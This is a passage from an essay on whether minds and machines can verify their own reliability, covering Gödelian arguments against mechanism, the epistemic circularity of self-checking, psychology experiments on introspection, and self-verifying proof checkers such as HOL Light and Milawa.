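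She can show that some theories are consistent. She might derive the consistency of PA from stronger principles, for example, although a machine that used those principles could do the same. Nobody knows how to do this for other theories, such as Koellner's example of PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. If the hypothesis were false, PA could prove that it is false, so this theory is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could always tell whether a theory is consistent could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. An argument that assumes at the outset that people have this ability therefore already assumes that they are not machines.

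*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the possibility of digital consciousness, summarises the argument as relying on our ability to intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems. Even if we have that ability, the argument works only if we can also recognise the consistency of the one system that captures our own reasoning.

It also isn't obvious that the mind can always outdo the machine. Lucas says that a mind can take account of any rule for adding Gödel sentences. But the progressions studied by Turing and Feferman show that it gets harder and harder to tell which rules are legitimate, and Lucas gives no reason to think that people can always tell. The step from F to G(F) is routine by comparison. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out that this step is itself an algorithm, so it seems an unlikely example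 of an ability that no algorithm has.

Lucas has an answer about consistency. The mechanist in his game claims that the machine is equivalent to Lucas's own mind, so if the mechanist is right and Lucas is consistent, the machine is consistent too. Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas replies that an inconsistent theory proves everything, whereas people accept some statements and reject others, and give up a contradiction once they notice it. He regards our inconsistencies as mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. He even thinks that we can decide to be consistent by resolving to remove any contradiction that appears.

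But this resolution guarantees only that we will discard any contradiction we find. Lucas concedes that a contradiction might be so obscure that it has never turned up, and that the intuitive theory of sets contained one like this. His evidence for his own consistency is therefore that no contradiction has turned up so far. That may be good evidence, but a machine could accept its own consistency on the same grounds, and a programmer could give it the same policy of removing contradictions.

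### A machine that does not know which machine it is

Even if I could be certain of my own consistency, I would still need to know that F is the theory that captures my reasoning. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that I might be a machine without being able to know which one. Shapiro explains in a 2006 mailing-list post, *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, that Gödel's theorem implies that if an ideal version of me is a certain program, I cannot prove that I am that program, though I might have very good inductive evidence that I am.

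Lucas replied in *Satan stultified* (1968) that he had never offered a direct proof, only a method for refuting any particular machine a mechanist proposes. If the mechanist won't say anything about which machine we are, Lucas thinks, mechanism has no content left. This seems wrong. If some unknown program produces everything I could ever prove, then by Gödel's disjunction there are arithmetical truths I could never prove, which is a substantial claim about me. Someone else might also find out which program I am, and if she was right to trust it, she could correctly assert its consistency, which I could not prove.

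Koellner makes Benacerraf's point precise with a formal theory called EAT, which William Reinhardt and others developed. EAT adds a notion of truth and an operator K to PA, where "K A" means that the ideal mathematician can prove A. Under its axioms, she can prove every truth of logic and draws every simple inference. Whatever she can prove is true, and she can prove that she can prove it. No real mathematician meets these conditions, but Koellner assumes them because they help Lucas's side. If mechanism still can't be refuted, the failure counts more heavily against Lucas's argument.

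Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He also distinguished three versions of mechanism:

- Some program produces exactly what the ideal mathematician can prove.
- The ideal mathematician can prove that there is such a program.
- There is a particular program such that the ideal mathematician can prove that it is the one.

EAT refutes the last of these, but Reinhardt proved that the first is consistent with EAT, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that the second is too. Under EAT, an ideal mathematician could know that she is a machine, but not which machine. Koellner suggests that Lucas's side confused these claims and mistook an argument against the last for an argument against them all. EAT covers every assumption that Lucas states explicitly, so he would need a further one to refute mechanism.

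### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he concluded from it, among other things, that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two separate arguments in the later book.

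Penrose first argues that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers agrees, since we would expect this if we were a sound formal theory F. Penrose therefore has to show that we could recognise F as sound. He says that F would consist of axioms and rules, that we could see the axioms are true, and that we would hardly rely on rules we found fundamentally dubious.

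Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain. A lemma by William Craig guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same results, but these rules might be as complicated as the simulation. Nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid. We could still use them without finding them dubious, because we would not know what they were.

Penrose's second argument is more interesting because it avoids Benacerraf's objection. I only have to suppose that I am a particular machine, not discover which one I am. Chalmers's simplified version goes as follows.

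1. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F captures my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. On this supposition, F is therefore sound, and so is the larger theory F′, which consists of F and the statement "I am F".
3. So I can conclude that F′'s Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But in making the supposition I am reasoning with F plus "I am F", which is F′.
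6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same argument works for any other formal theory.

Chalmers says this shows only that I cannot *know* that I am F. Even that would be a striking result, since it would mean we could not discover through brain science that a person is a certain program.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is in step 2, which assumes that I know I am sound. His reason, which he owes to Daryl McCullough, is an adaptation of Löb's theorem. He replaces "T proves" with "I believe" and assumes the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. The first is that if I can assert something with complete certainty, I can assert that I believe it. The second is that I know that I draw simple inferences. The third is that I know that if I believe something, I believe that I believe it. He then adds the assumption that I am completely certain that I don't believe a contradiction.

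Gödel's technique supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would believe both that I believe it and that I don't, which is a contradiction. I can work this out for myself, and I am certain that I don't believe a contradiction, so I conclude that I don't believe G. This is equivalent to G, so I now believe G, and therefore believe a contradiction.

This derivation doesn't assume that I am a machine. If it is correct, Penrose blames the wrong assumption when he rejects Computation, because even a mind that no program could imitate could not be completely certain of its own consistency.

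However, the derivation requires a very orderly believer, who draws the relevant inferences and keeps track of her own beliefs. It rules out complete certainty but not reasonable confidence. It also depends on how belief or knowledge is expressed. The ideal mathematician of EAT knows that whatever she can prove is true, yet EAT is consistent, because one cannot construct a sentence like G in EAT about what she can prove. Koellner notes that contradictions return under fairly general conditions if one treats absolute provability as a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences. People have no trouble talking about their own sentences, so it is hard to see why a theory of human knowledge should exclude such talk.

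Penrose's second argument is difficult to formalise because it needs these richer forms of expression. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, argues that it seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, in which case its premises are inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses a theory called DTK, which can express the truth of sentences that are themselves about truth. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half of it, and Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* also finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. It does present a theory in which Penrose's general strategy gives a sound argument against mechanism, but rejects that argument as implausible because it relies on a pathological feature.

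Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that clearing up the paradoxes about concepts such as truth would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. The proposed solutions have not yet led to such a proof. The logician Martin Davis was convinced that human brains cannot surpass incompleteness, but he denied that Gödel's theorem could settle the matter. *Martin Davis* (2025) quotes his view that the theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion".

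The most recent replies also argue for symmetry. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov argues that his selector proofs undercut Lucas and Penrose, because a machine can verify its own consistency in the sense that matters. But the machine still cannot prove Con(F), and Lucas could reply that a person can see that Con(F) is true. Putnam's objection is better because it applies to Con(F) itself and needs no new definition of consistency. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that human reasoning, if modeled as a finite formal system, has the same incompleteness as a language model. Lucas and Penrose deny that human reasoning can be modeled that way.

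### Fallible people and fallible machines

Turing had questioned how mathematicians and machines were being compared before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was designing, Turing considered an argument that machines cannot be intelligent. According to this argument, no machine can correctly sort all the formulas of certain logical systems into provable and unprovable ones, so any machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. But a mathematician would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision.

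Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. A mathematician who tries out new methods also makes blunders, but we overlook them and give him another chance. We could let the machine make occasional mistakes too, instead of requiring it to stay silent whenever it might be wrong. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine can show if it is allowed to make mistakes.

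Applying Gödel's theorem to a mathematician requires saying which formal theory represents her. If the theory contains everything she ever asserts, it is probably inconsistent, in which case the theorem does not apply. If it contains only what she would never withdraw, it may be consistent, but there may be no program that lists its axioms, which the theorem also requires. Neither a person nor a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them obviously satisfies the theorem's conditions.

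A program can do more if it is allowed to correct its answers. For example, a program asked whether another program halts can first answer "runs forever" and then run that program. If the other program stops, it changes its answer to "halts". Its last answer is always correct, even though no program can solve the halting problem. But an observer who sees "runs forever" can't generally tell whether that answer is final.

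Lucas discusses a similar machine that the logician Hartley Rogers proposed in 1957. It adds unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture to its axioms and removes them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas says that Gödel's method still works because the machine follows definite rules. That reason is not enough, since a program may be unable to list the statements that the machine will never remove. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* restores a version of Gödel's result for reasoners who make and revise errors but eventually settle on their answers. The paper treats human knowledge this way, on the grounds that people may be inconsistent now but appear to converge on the truth. Even if they do, nobody can tell from today's beliefs which ones will last.

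It is therefore fair to compare an ideal mathematician with an ideal machine, or a working mathematician with a fallible machine. Much of the appeal of Lucas's argument comes from comparing a working mathematician's confidence in her own consistency with what an infallible machine can prove. In either fair comparison, Gödel's theorem has not been shown to give the mathematician or the machine an advantage. Panigrahy and Sharan, whose own results limit what an AI system can certify, likewise say they are not trying to separate AI from human reasoning.

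Despite this symmetry, working mathematicians and fallible machines can make mistakes at very different rates. In the same lecture, Turing recommended that programs for the ACE frequently test mathematical identities that should hold if everything is working. When a test failed, the machine would stop and display which one. The number of errors such tests catch depends on the tests and on the kinds of error the machine makes, so one would have to try them to find out.

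## An evolved mind that judges its own reliability

Turing could test the ACE because he already knew which identities should hold. A person who wants to know whether her eyesight, memory and reasoning are reliable in general has no such answers to check them against, because she learned everything she knows by using them. If unguided natural selection produced these faculties, she has no designer's specification to consult either. Philosophers disagree about whether this origin is a reason to trust the faculties or to doubt them.

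### Checking perception with perception

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that using reason to show that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this is useless because the man will say yes whether he is honest or not.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines the problem for sense perception. He counts perception as reliable if it tends to produce mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter, even if it would fail in others, such as one where a demon controls our experiences. The simplest evidence would be a track record. We would collect many perceptual beliefs, find out which are true, and infer that perception is reliable if, say, 97% are.

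Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I am relying on sight. I could set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photographs. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that we could calculate where the goldfinch must have been, as astronomers calculated the position of Neptune before anyone had seen it. That wouldn't help, because the evidence for the theory and the facts that go into the calculation would come from observation. Successful predictions are no better as evidence, since we have to look to see whether they came true.

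Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The premises of the track-record argument state only particular beliefs and facts, and none mentions the reliability of perception. But anyone who accepts these premises is already trusting perception in practice. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Descartes tried to establish the reliability of the senses by reason alone, and Alston hasn't shown that such an argument must fail.

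Alston thinks the track-record argument can justify the belief that perception is reliable, even though the argument is circular. Suppose that seeming to see a tree is enough to justify believing that there is a tree, provided that one has no reason to think otherwise. Then a person can be justified in accepting the argument's premises without first having any view about the reliability of perception, and she can infer from them that perception is reliable.

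His defence of this supposition also answers the premise Regress. One objection is that the experience justifies the belief only if the person is also justified in thinking that such experiences are reliable. But by the same reasoning, she would need another justified belief about the reliability of the experience combined with that further belief, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to help justify a belief without anyone having verified that the condition holds, and Alston sees no reason why this shouldn't happen at the start.

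This avoids the regress, but it does little to help a person decide which sources to trust. The argument can't convince anyone who doubts perception, because they would reject its premises. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston adds that a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way. If gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is, so the argument doesn't separate good sources from bad ones. A consistency proof for PA within PA would have the same weakness.

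### The driver who checks her fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel described a simple case of this kind in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. Each day she looks at the gauge and reasons as follows.

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the reading matches the contents of the tank.

On other days the gauge reads "half" or "empty", and she reasons the same way. After many days she has a long list of matches and no mismatches, so she infers that the gauge is reliable.

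Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so line 1 is justified. The gauge is reliable, so line 2 is justified as well. Line 3 follows from the other two, and after repeating these steps she can infer by induction that the gauge is reliable. Reliabilism therefore implies that she has learned this just by reading the gauge. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

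Bootstrapping cannot detect failure because Roxanne compares the gauge's reading with a belief about the tank that she took from that same reading. If the gauge were stuck at "full" while the tank ran dry, she would still record a match every day until the car stopped. A perfect record was certain whether or not the gauge worked, so it isn't evidence for either possibility.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator starts without justification for believing some claim. She knows that the investigation won't give her any justification for believing the opposite, and that she will end up justified in believing the claim if it is true. Titelbaum argues that, apart from some special cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation. He compares it to a king's attempt to find out whether his jester is a ladies'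 man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear such stories in either case, so he learns nothing about the jester even if they are all true.

The problem arises even without induction. Titelbaum describes a variant in which Roxanne knows beforehand that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading then gives her a "match", from which she can deduce that the gauge is always right.

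Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory, reliabilist or not, on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Alston's defence of the track-record argument depends on such a theory. Requiring knowledge of the source's reliability first would avoid this problem but create another, because we can usually learn that a source is reliable only by finding that some of its reports are true. Checking those reports requires either the same source or another one whose reliability we must already know. James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to scepticism.

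Roxanne can solve her own problem more easily with a dipstick. If the gauge is stuck at "full" and the tank is half empty, the dipstick will come out half dry. She still relies on her eyes to read both instruments, so the check isn't independent of everything she might doubt. Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about what "independent" means here. For this purpose, it is enough that a fault in the gauge doesn't by itself make the dipstick give the same wrong reading.

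Someone checking perception as a whole is better placed than Roxanne with her gauge, because perception can produce evidence against itself. A straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so sight and touch cannot both be right about its shape. Predictions based on observation also sometimes fail. Checking the senses against one another is epistemically circular, but it can reveal that one of them is unreliable, as when people discover that they are colour-blind or hard of hearing. It cannot reveal a correlated error, one that affects all of a person's senses and her memory alike.

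### Plantinga's argument

Alvin Plantinga thinks evolution gives some people a positive reason to suspect such an error. He sets out his case in *Evolution versus Naturalism*.

He argues against naturalism, the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He claims that the combination of naturalism and evolution undermines itself. He does not object to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided.

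Let N be naturalism, E the claim that our faculties evolved as current theory describes, and R the claim that they are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. Plantinga asks for the value of P(R | N & E), the probability of R given N and E. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce, and it affects beliefs only through their connection with behaviour. To avoid flattering ourselves, he suggests that we consider creatures like us on another planet. There are four possibilities:

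- Their beliefs do not cause their behaviour.
- Their beliefs cause behaviour through the physical properties of neurons, while the content of the beliefs makes no difference.
- The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour, but it does so harmfully.
- The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour, and it does so usefully.

P(R | N & E) is the average of the probabilities of R in these four cases, weighted by how probable each case is. Plantinga argues that in the first two, selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones, so R is improbable. He thinks R is fairly improbable in the third case too.

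Plantinga argues that R is less probable than one might expect even in the fourth case, which most people accept as true of themselves. Behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs, so a false belief can produce useful behaviour if it comes with a suitable desire. His example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a tiger. Paul might survive by running away because he doesn't want the tiger to eat him. But he would also survive if he thought the tiger was a friendly pussycat, wanted to pet it, and believed that running away from it was the best way to do so.

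Merricks (2002) outlines the rest of the argument in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*. If P(R | N & E) is low, or if nobody can tell what it is, anyone who accepts N and E has a *defeater* for R, meaning a reason to give it up. Nothing can remove this defeater, so they also have a reason to give up every other belief their faculties produced, including N.

### The replies to Plantinga

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object first that R is too crude, because human faculties are reliable about some subjects, unreliable about others, and of unknown reliability about still others. They argue that we should replace R with a long list of claims, one for each subject. A good theory can predict every item on the list well and still give the whole list a low probability. If it gives each of 300 independent items a probability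 of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 5%.

They also think Plantinga ignores which traits were available. Selection can act only on variants that actually occur, not on every variant we can imagine. The fact that zebras run from lions instead of shooting them doesn't show that machine guns would have been less useful. Paul's peculiar combination of beliefs and desires would have saved him, but Plantinga gives no reason to think that our ancestors ever had such combinations.

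Fitelson and Sober point out that beliefs and behaviour can be correlated even in creatures whose beliefs don't cause their behaviour, because both may have a common cause. In some human populations, for example, resistance to malaria is correlated with anaemia because one gene causes both. If the same brain events cause beliefs and actions, selection on actions might also affect beliefs. Nobody can then tell by reasoning alone how probable R is, where R is the claim that the creatures' cognitive faculties are reliable.

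Paul's case is also weaker than it looks, because he runs when there is a tiger and stays put when there isn't. His beliefs therefore have to track where tigers are, however wrong he is about what they want. Fitelson and Sober discuss another of Plantinga's examples, in which people believe of every tree that it is a "witch-tree". These people know where the trees are even though they are wrong about witches. If we assess R separately for each subject, such cases suggest that selection can produce reliable beliefs about where nearby objects are along with unreliable beliefs about their nature.

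Fitelson and Sober's last objection to Plantinga's claim about R is that even if reliable faculties were an improbable result of evolution, we could still have plenty of evidence that we evolved. Similarly, the probability of drawing the seven of diamonds from an ordinary pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it shouldn't conclude that the pack is abnormal if she has good evidence that it is ordinary.

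They made this point against a preliminary argument, which used R as evidence that N and E are probably false. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted that this argument contained an error but said the main argument was unaffected. He has some reason to say so, because a person who already has a defeater for R cannot remove it by citing fossils, which she relies on her faculties to study.

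The dispute is then about whether a low P(R | N & E) is a defeater at all. It may not be, since we routinely accept that improbable things have happened, as in the pack of cards example. Lee (2009) argues in *Does Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism work?* that if the probability is merely unknown, this doesn't give the naturalist an undefeated reason to abandon R. Neels argues in *Interpreting the probabilities in Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism* that Plantinga's other views restrict what he can mean by "probability" here, so his argument applies less widely than he claims. Plantinga's reasoning about probabilities also comes from the faculties it calls into question, so if it gave us good reason to distrust all of them, we would have to distrust the reasoning too.

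### Being tested and being able to show it

The strongest reason to think selection made some faculties reliable is that it tested them against something other than their own output. An ape that misjudges the distance to the next branch falls, whatever it believes about its eyesight. A bad faculty can fail this test, so selection is more like checking a fuel gauge with a dipstick than like Roxanne's notes, which compare the gauge only with its own readings.

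But the test covered only some subjects. Plantinga says that if useful behaviour does make reliable faculties likely, this applies only to beliefs connected with survival and reproduction. Hardly anyone, he notes, has needed to prove Gödel's theorems to survive. Fitelson and Sober likewise say that we should expect evolution to produce reliable beliefs about practical matters and less reliable ones about philosophy, theology and theoretical science. The test also selected for useful behaviour rather than truth. An animal that often sees predators that aren't there may do better than an accurate one if a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator is fatal.

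Even if natural selection made our minds reliable, we cannot show that it did without relying on them. A carefully calibrated thermometer is just as accurate if the factory loses its certificate, but its owner cannot tell that from the thermometer. Similarly, selection left no records that we can consult directly. We know about it only through biology, which relies on perception, memory and reasoning. Arguing that our eyes are reliable because our ancestors survived is therefore epistemically circular.

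Using our minds to check their own reliability is circular, but it still has some value, because research in biology and psychology could have turned up evidence against that reliability, and it has. Fitelson and Sober cite work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others suggesting that people reason with rules of thumb that lead to systematic errors.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert argues that because brains use more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, we should expect natural selection to have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to live as social omnivores in Africa. If a complete science requires abilities that were of no use there and are not by-products of useful ones, we probably lack them.

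Wolpert adds a statistical argument. No other species can understand even human science, so they all lack some of the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. Humans are the only species for which we can't tell. If we treat the billions of other species as a sample, he says, we should conclude that humans almost certainly lack some of these abilities too. He admits that this inference is crude. We know that other species are deficient because they can't follow our science, and humans can, so other species are a poor sample for predicting our case. The argument from cost is better. It concerns what we are unable to think of rather than how often we are wrong, and a mind might miss a great deal while being accurate about everything it does consider.

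### What experiments show about self-knowledge

Philosophers ask whether a mind can check itself at all, and psychologists have measured how well minds do it, usually in studies where the experimenter knows something about the participant that the participant does not.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 people chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and many other studies that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour. People explain their own behaviour with the same general theories they would use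 to explain anyone else's, so the accuracy of their explanations depends on whether those theories are correct.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that people may have inspected the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one whenever it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then have affected only the order of inspection, and someone who denied choosing a pair because it was on the right would have been describing her reasons accurately.

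In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more direct way to catch false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, in some trials, asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of these trials. Including participants who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the detection rate to no more than 26%. Many participants explained why they had preferred the face they had actually rejected, and some cited features that only that face had, such as earrings.

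This experiment shows that people can give a false explanation without noticing anything wrong, so the feeling that an explanation is right is weak evidence for it. It doesn't show that people's ordinary explanations are usually false. Researchers can run similar tests on language models, whose reports about themselves need separate treatment.

People are better at judging whether they have got something right, though some are much better than others. In 2010, Stephen Fleming and colleagues asked 32 people to say which of two brief displays contained a patch with higher contrast, and then to rate their confidence. A computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. They then measured how well each person's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. One can think of the measure as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence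 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Someone whose confidence carried no information would score 0.5, and someone who always knew when they were wrong would score 1.

The participants differed considerably on this measure, although they were almost equally good at the task. Those with better scores also tended to have more grey matter in a region at the front of the brain, but with only 32 people, this link is less secure than the differences in behaviour. Those differences matter for the claim of equal limits because two people can make the same number of mistakes while one has a much better idea of which answers to check again. After the same effort spent checking, that person will have fewer mistakes left.

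Some animals can judge their own reliability without language. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, gave them a memory test, which they could decline on two-thirds of the trials. A right answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive food for certain. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on those they had to take. On some trials Hampton left out the picture, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined far more often.

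The monkeys chose before seeing the test, so they could not have based their choice on how hard it looked. Hampton concluded that they knew when they remembered. A cautious reading is that something about the state of their memory guided the choice, which doesn't require a monkey to think about its own mind. Even on that reading, the monkeys performed a kind of bounded verification. They had no general proof that their memories were reliable, but they could tell when to rely on them well enough to get more of the food they liked.

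### A Gödel sentence in the immune system

The economist Sheri Markose thinks that evolution has also produced systems that use the logic behind Gödel's theorem. *Gödelian embodied self-referential genomic intelligence* (Markose, 2025) compares the genome to a blockchain, a digital record that is very hard to alter once written. Viruses and mobile pieces of DNA can change or hijack genetic instructions, as malicious software does with a computer's. She argues that the vertebrate immune system detects these attacks by self-reference.

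Markose starts with the thymus, the organ where immune cells called T cells mature. According to the research she cites, the thymus displays the products of about 85% of the genes the body uses, so the body keeps a sample of itself for reference. T-cell receptors vary enormously because cells shuffle the genes that code for them. Markose interprets these receptors as advance guesses about how an attacker might change the body's instructions. She says that when a real attack matches a guess, the affected gene "self-reports" the attack by constructing a Gödel sentence.

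The evidence supports the biology better than it supports the Gödel sentence. The article is a perspective piece that reports no new experiment, and Markose presents several of its main ideas as tentative. She calls it a testable hypothesis that a failure in updating the relevant code explains why the immune system sometimes doesn't produce new antibodies, and a conjecture that the same mechanism lets brains distinguish oneself from others. For the conjecture, she cites a study in which rodents lacking interferon gamma, a signalling molecule, had trouble with social behaviour as well as immunity. That result suggests that both depend on the same molecule, but it doesn't show that they use the same logic.

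The analogy is also doubtful. Markose says the immune system's Gödel sentence signals an impossible state, like 0 = 1. But PA refutes 0 = 1, whereas if PA proves only truths, it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. An immune cell that recognises an infected cell has settled whether that cell is infected, so the detection doesn't resemble a sentence that a theory leaves undecided. Comparing cells with a stored sample would explain the detection without any Gödel sentence.

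As T cells mature, the thymus tests them against a sample of the body's own proteins and eliminates most of the cells that react strongly. The process is imperfect, since some people develop autoimmune diseases and some infections escape detection. It also depends on the sample being right. People with certain mutations in a gene called AIRE display fewer of their own proteins in the thymus, and their T cells attack healthy tissue. The T cells cannot detect the mistake because the body checked them against that same faulty sample.

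## A proof checker that is used to check itself

Like the thymus, a proof checker tests everything against a fixed standard, but its standard is a short list of rules that anyone can read. A checker is also a program, so people can prove things about it. If self-verification works well anywhere, it should work well here. Several groups have used a proof checker to check a proof of its own correctness.

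### How a small kernel checks proofs

HOL Light is a good example because its kernel, the part of the program that determines what counts as a theorem, is so small. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) describes a kernel of about 400 lines of code that applies ten rules of inference. The program uses higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about functions and sets as well as about individual objects.

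None of the ten rules says that equality works in both directions. If the kernel has already accepted *s* = *t*, it needs several steps to reach *t* = *s*:

1. *s* = *t*. This is the theorem it already has.
2. *s* = *s*. One rule allows the kernel to assert that anything equals itself.
3. (*s* = *s*) = (*t* = *s*). Equal functions applied to equal arguments give equal results, so by line 1 the kernel can put *t* for the first *s* without changing the truth value.
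4. *t* = *s*. If two statements have the same truth value and the first is a theorem, so is the second.

People who use HOL Light rarely write out steps like these. They run search programs that use the kernel to carry out thousands of them. HOL Light is written in OCaml, which lets only the kernel create objects of the type "theorem", so a search program can get a theorem only by having the kernel apply a rule. A search program with a bug may fail, or may prove something its user didn't want, but it cannot produce a theorem that the rules don't allow. This is true whether a careful mathematician, a careless student or an AI system wrote the program.

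Lean, which many mathematicians now use, applies the same idea differently. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the program has the right type. Anyone can store the finished proof and run a different checker on it later.

The theorems of Turing and Rice don't prevent the kernel from checking proofs, because it never has to decide whether a statement is provable. Somebody else supplies the proof, and the kernel only has to decide whether each step follows a rule. If it rejects the proof, the statement may still be true, and even provable.

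All this means that we have to trust the kernel instead of the author of the proof. The premise Regress still applies, but to the kernel's 400 lines of code rather than to everyone who submits a proof.

### What HOL Light can prove about itself

A kernel can be wrong because its logic allows a contradiction or because its code doesn't follow that logic. Gödel's theorem prevents a system from proving by its own means that its logic is free of contradictions, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking the code against the logic's rules.

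Harrison tried to cover both. He described the kernel's code in detail in HOL and then proved, in HOL Light, that whatever the described kernel derives is true in a certain model made of sets. A contradiction isn't true in any model, so the kernel cannot derive one.

Gödel's theorem limits how large a model HOL can prove to exist. HOL has an axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without that axiom, the model needs only one individual. Every type built from it is then finite, and all of these types fit inside one infinite set, which ordinary HOL has. With the axiom, the model needs an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold the whole series. Harrison therefore proved two theorems. Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent,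 and HOL with an extra axiom, which provides a larger universe of sets, proves that ordinary HOL is consistent. The extra axiom is easy to prove in set theory, but HOL Light itself doesn't assume it.

A proof in a stronger version of HOL will hardly reassure someone who doubts HOL, but Harrison says he was worried about the code. Nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved the renaming of variables, and such bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its argument *x* and always return a fixed value, also called *x*, of some unspecified type. If the kernel makes the two types the same without renaming either variable, the two *x*'s become one, and the function returns whatever it receives. Harrison proved that the kernel's procedure for detecting such clashes and renaming a variable is correct.

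A bug in HOL Light could in principle have made it accept a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would affect this particular proof. He also pointed out that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a checker with a similar logic but very different code. Unlike Roxanne's comparison of her fuel gauge with itself, his investigation could have revealed an error. If the renaming procedure had been wrong, an honest attempt to prove it right would probably have got stuck at the mistake.

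The proof has gaps. It covers a model of the code that leaves out some features of OCaml, and Harrison knew that OCaml programs could alter text strings the kernel relied on. The proof also leaves out the rules for introducing definitions, even though an early version of HOL had an error in those rules. Isabelle/HOL had such an error too. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that it allowed circular definitions from which a user could derive a contradiction. In a mailing-list post, Kubota quotes Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's developers, as saying that the flaw "concerns and endangers the very core of what we are doing".

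### Milawa, Candle, Coq and Lean

Jared Davis put self-verification to practical use in Milawa, the subject of his 2009 dissertation. Milawa's kernel accepts only very small steps, so its proofs become enormous. Davis wrote a second checker that accepts larger steps, then used the kernel to check a proof that anything the second checker accepts can also be proved in small steps. Milawa can then switch to the second checker, use it to verify a third, and so on.

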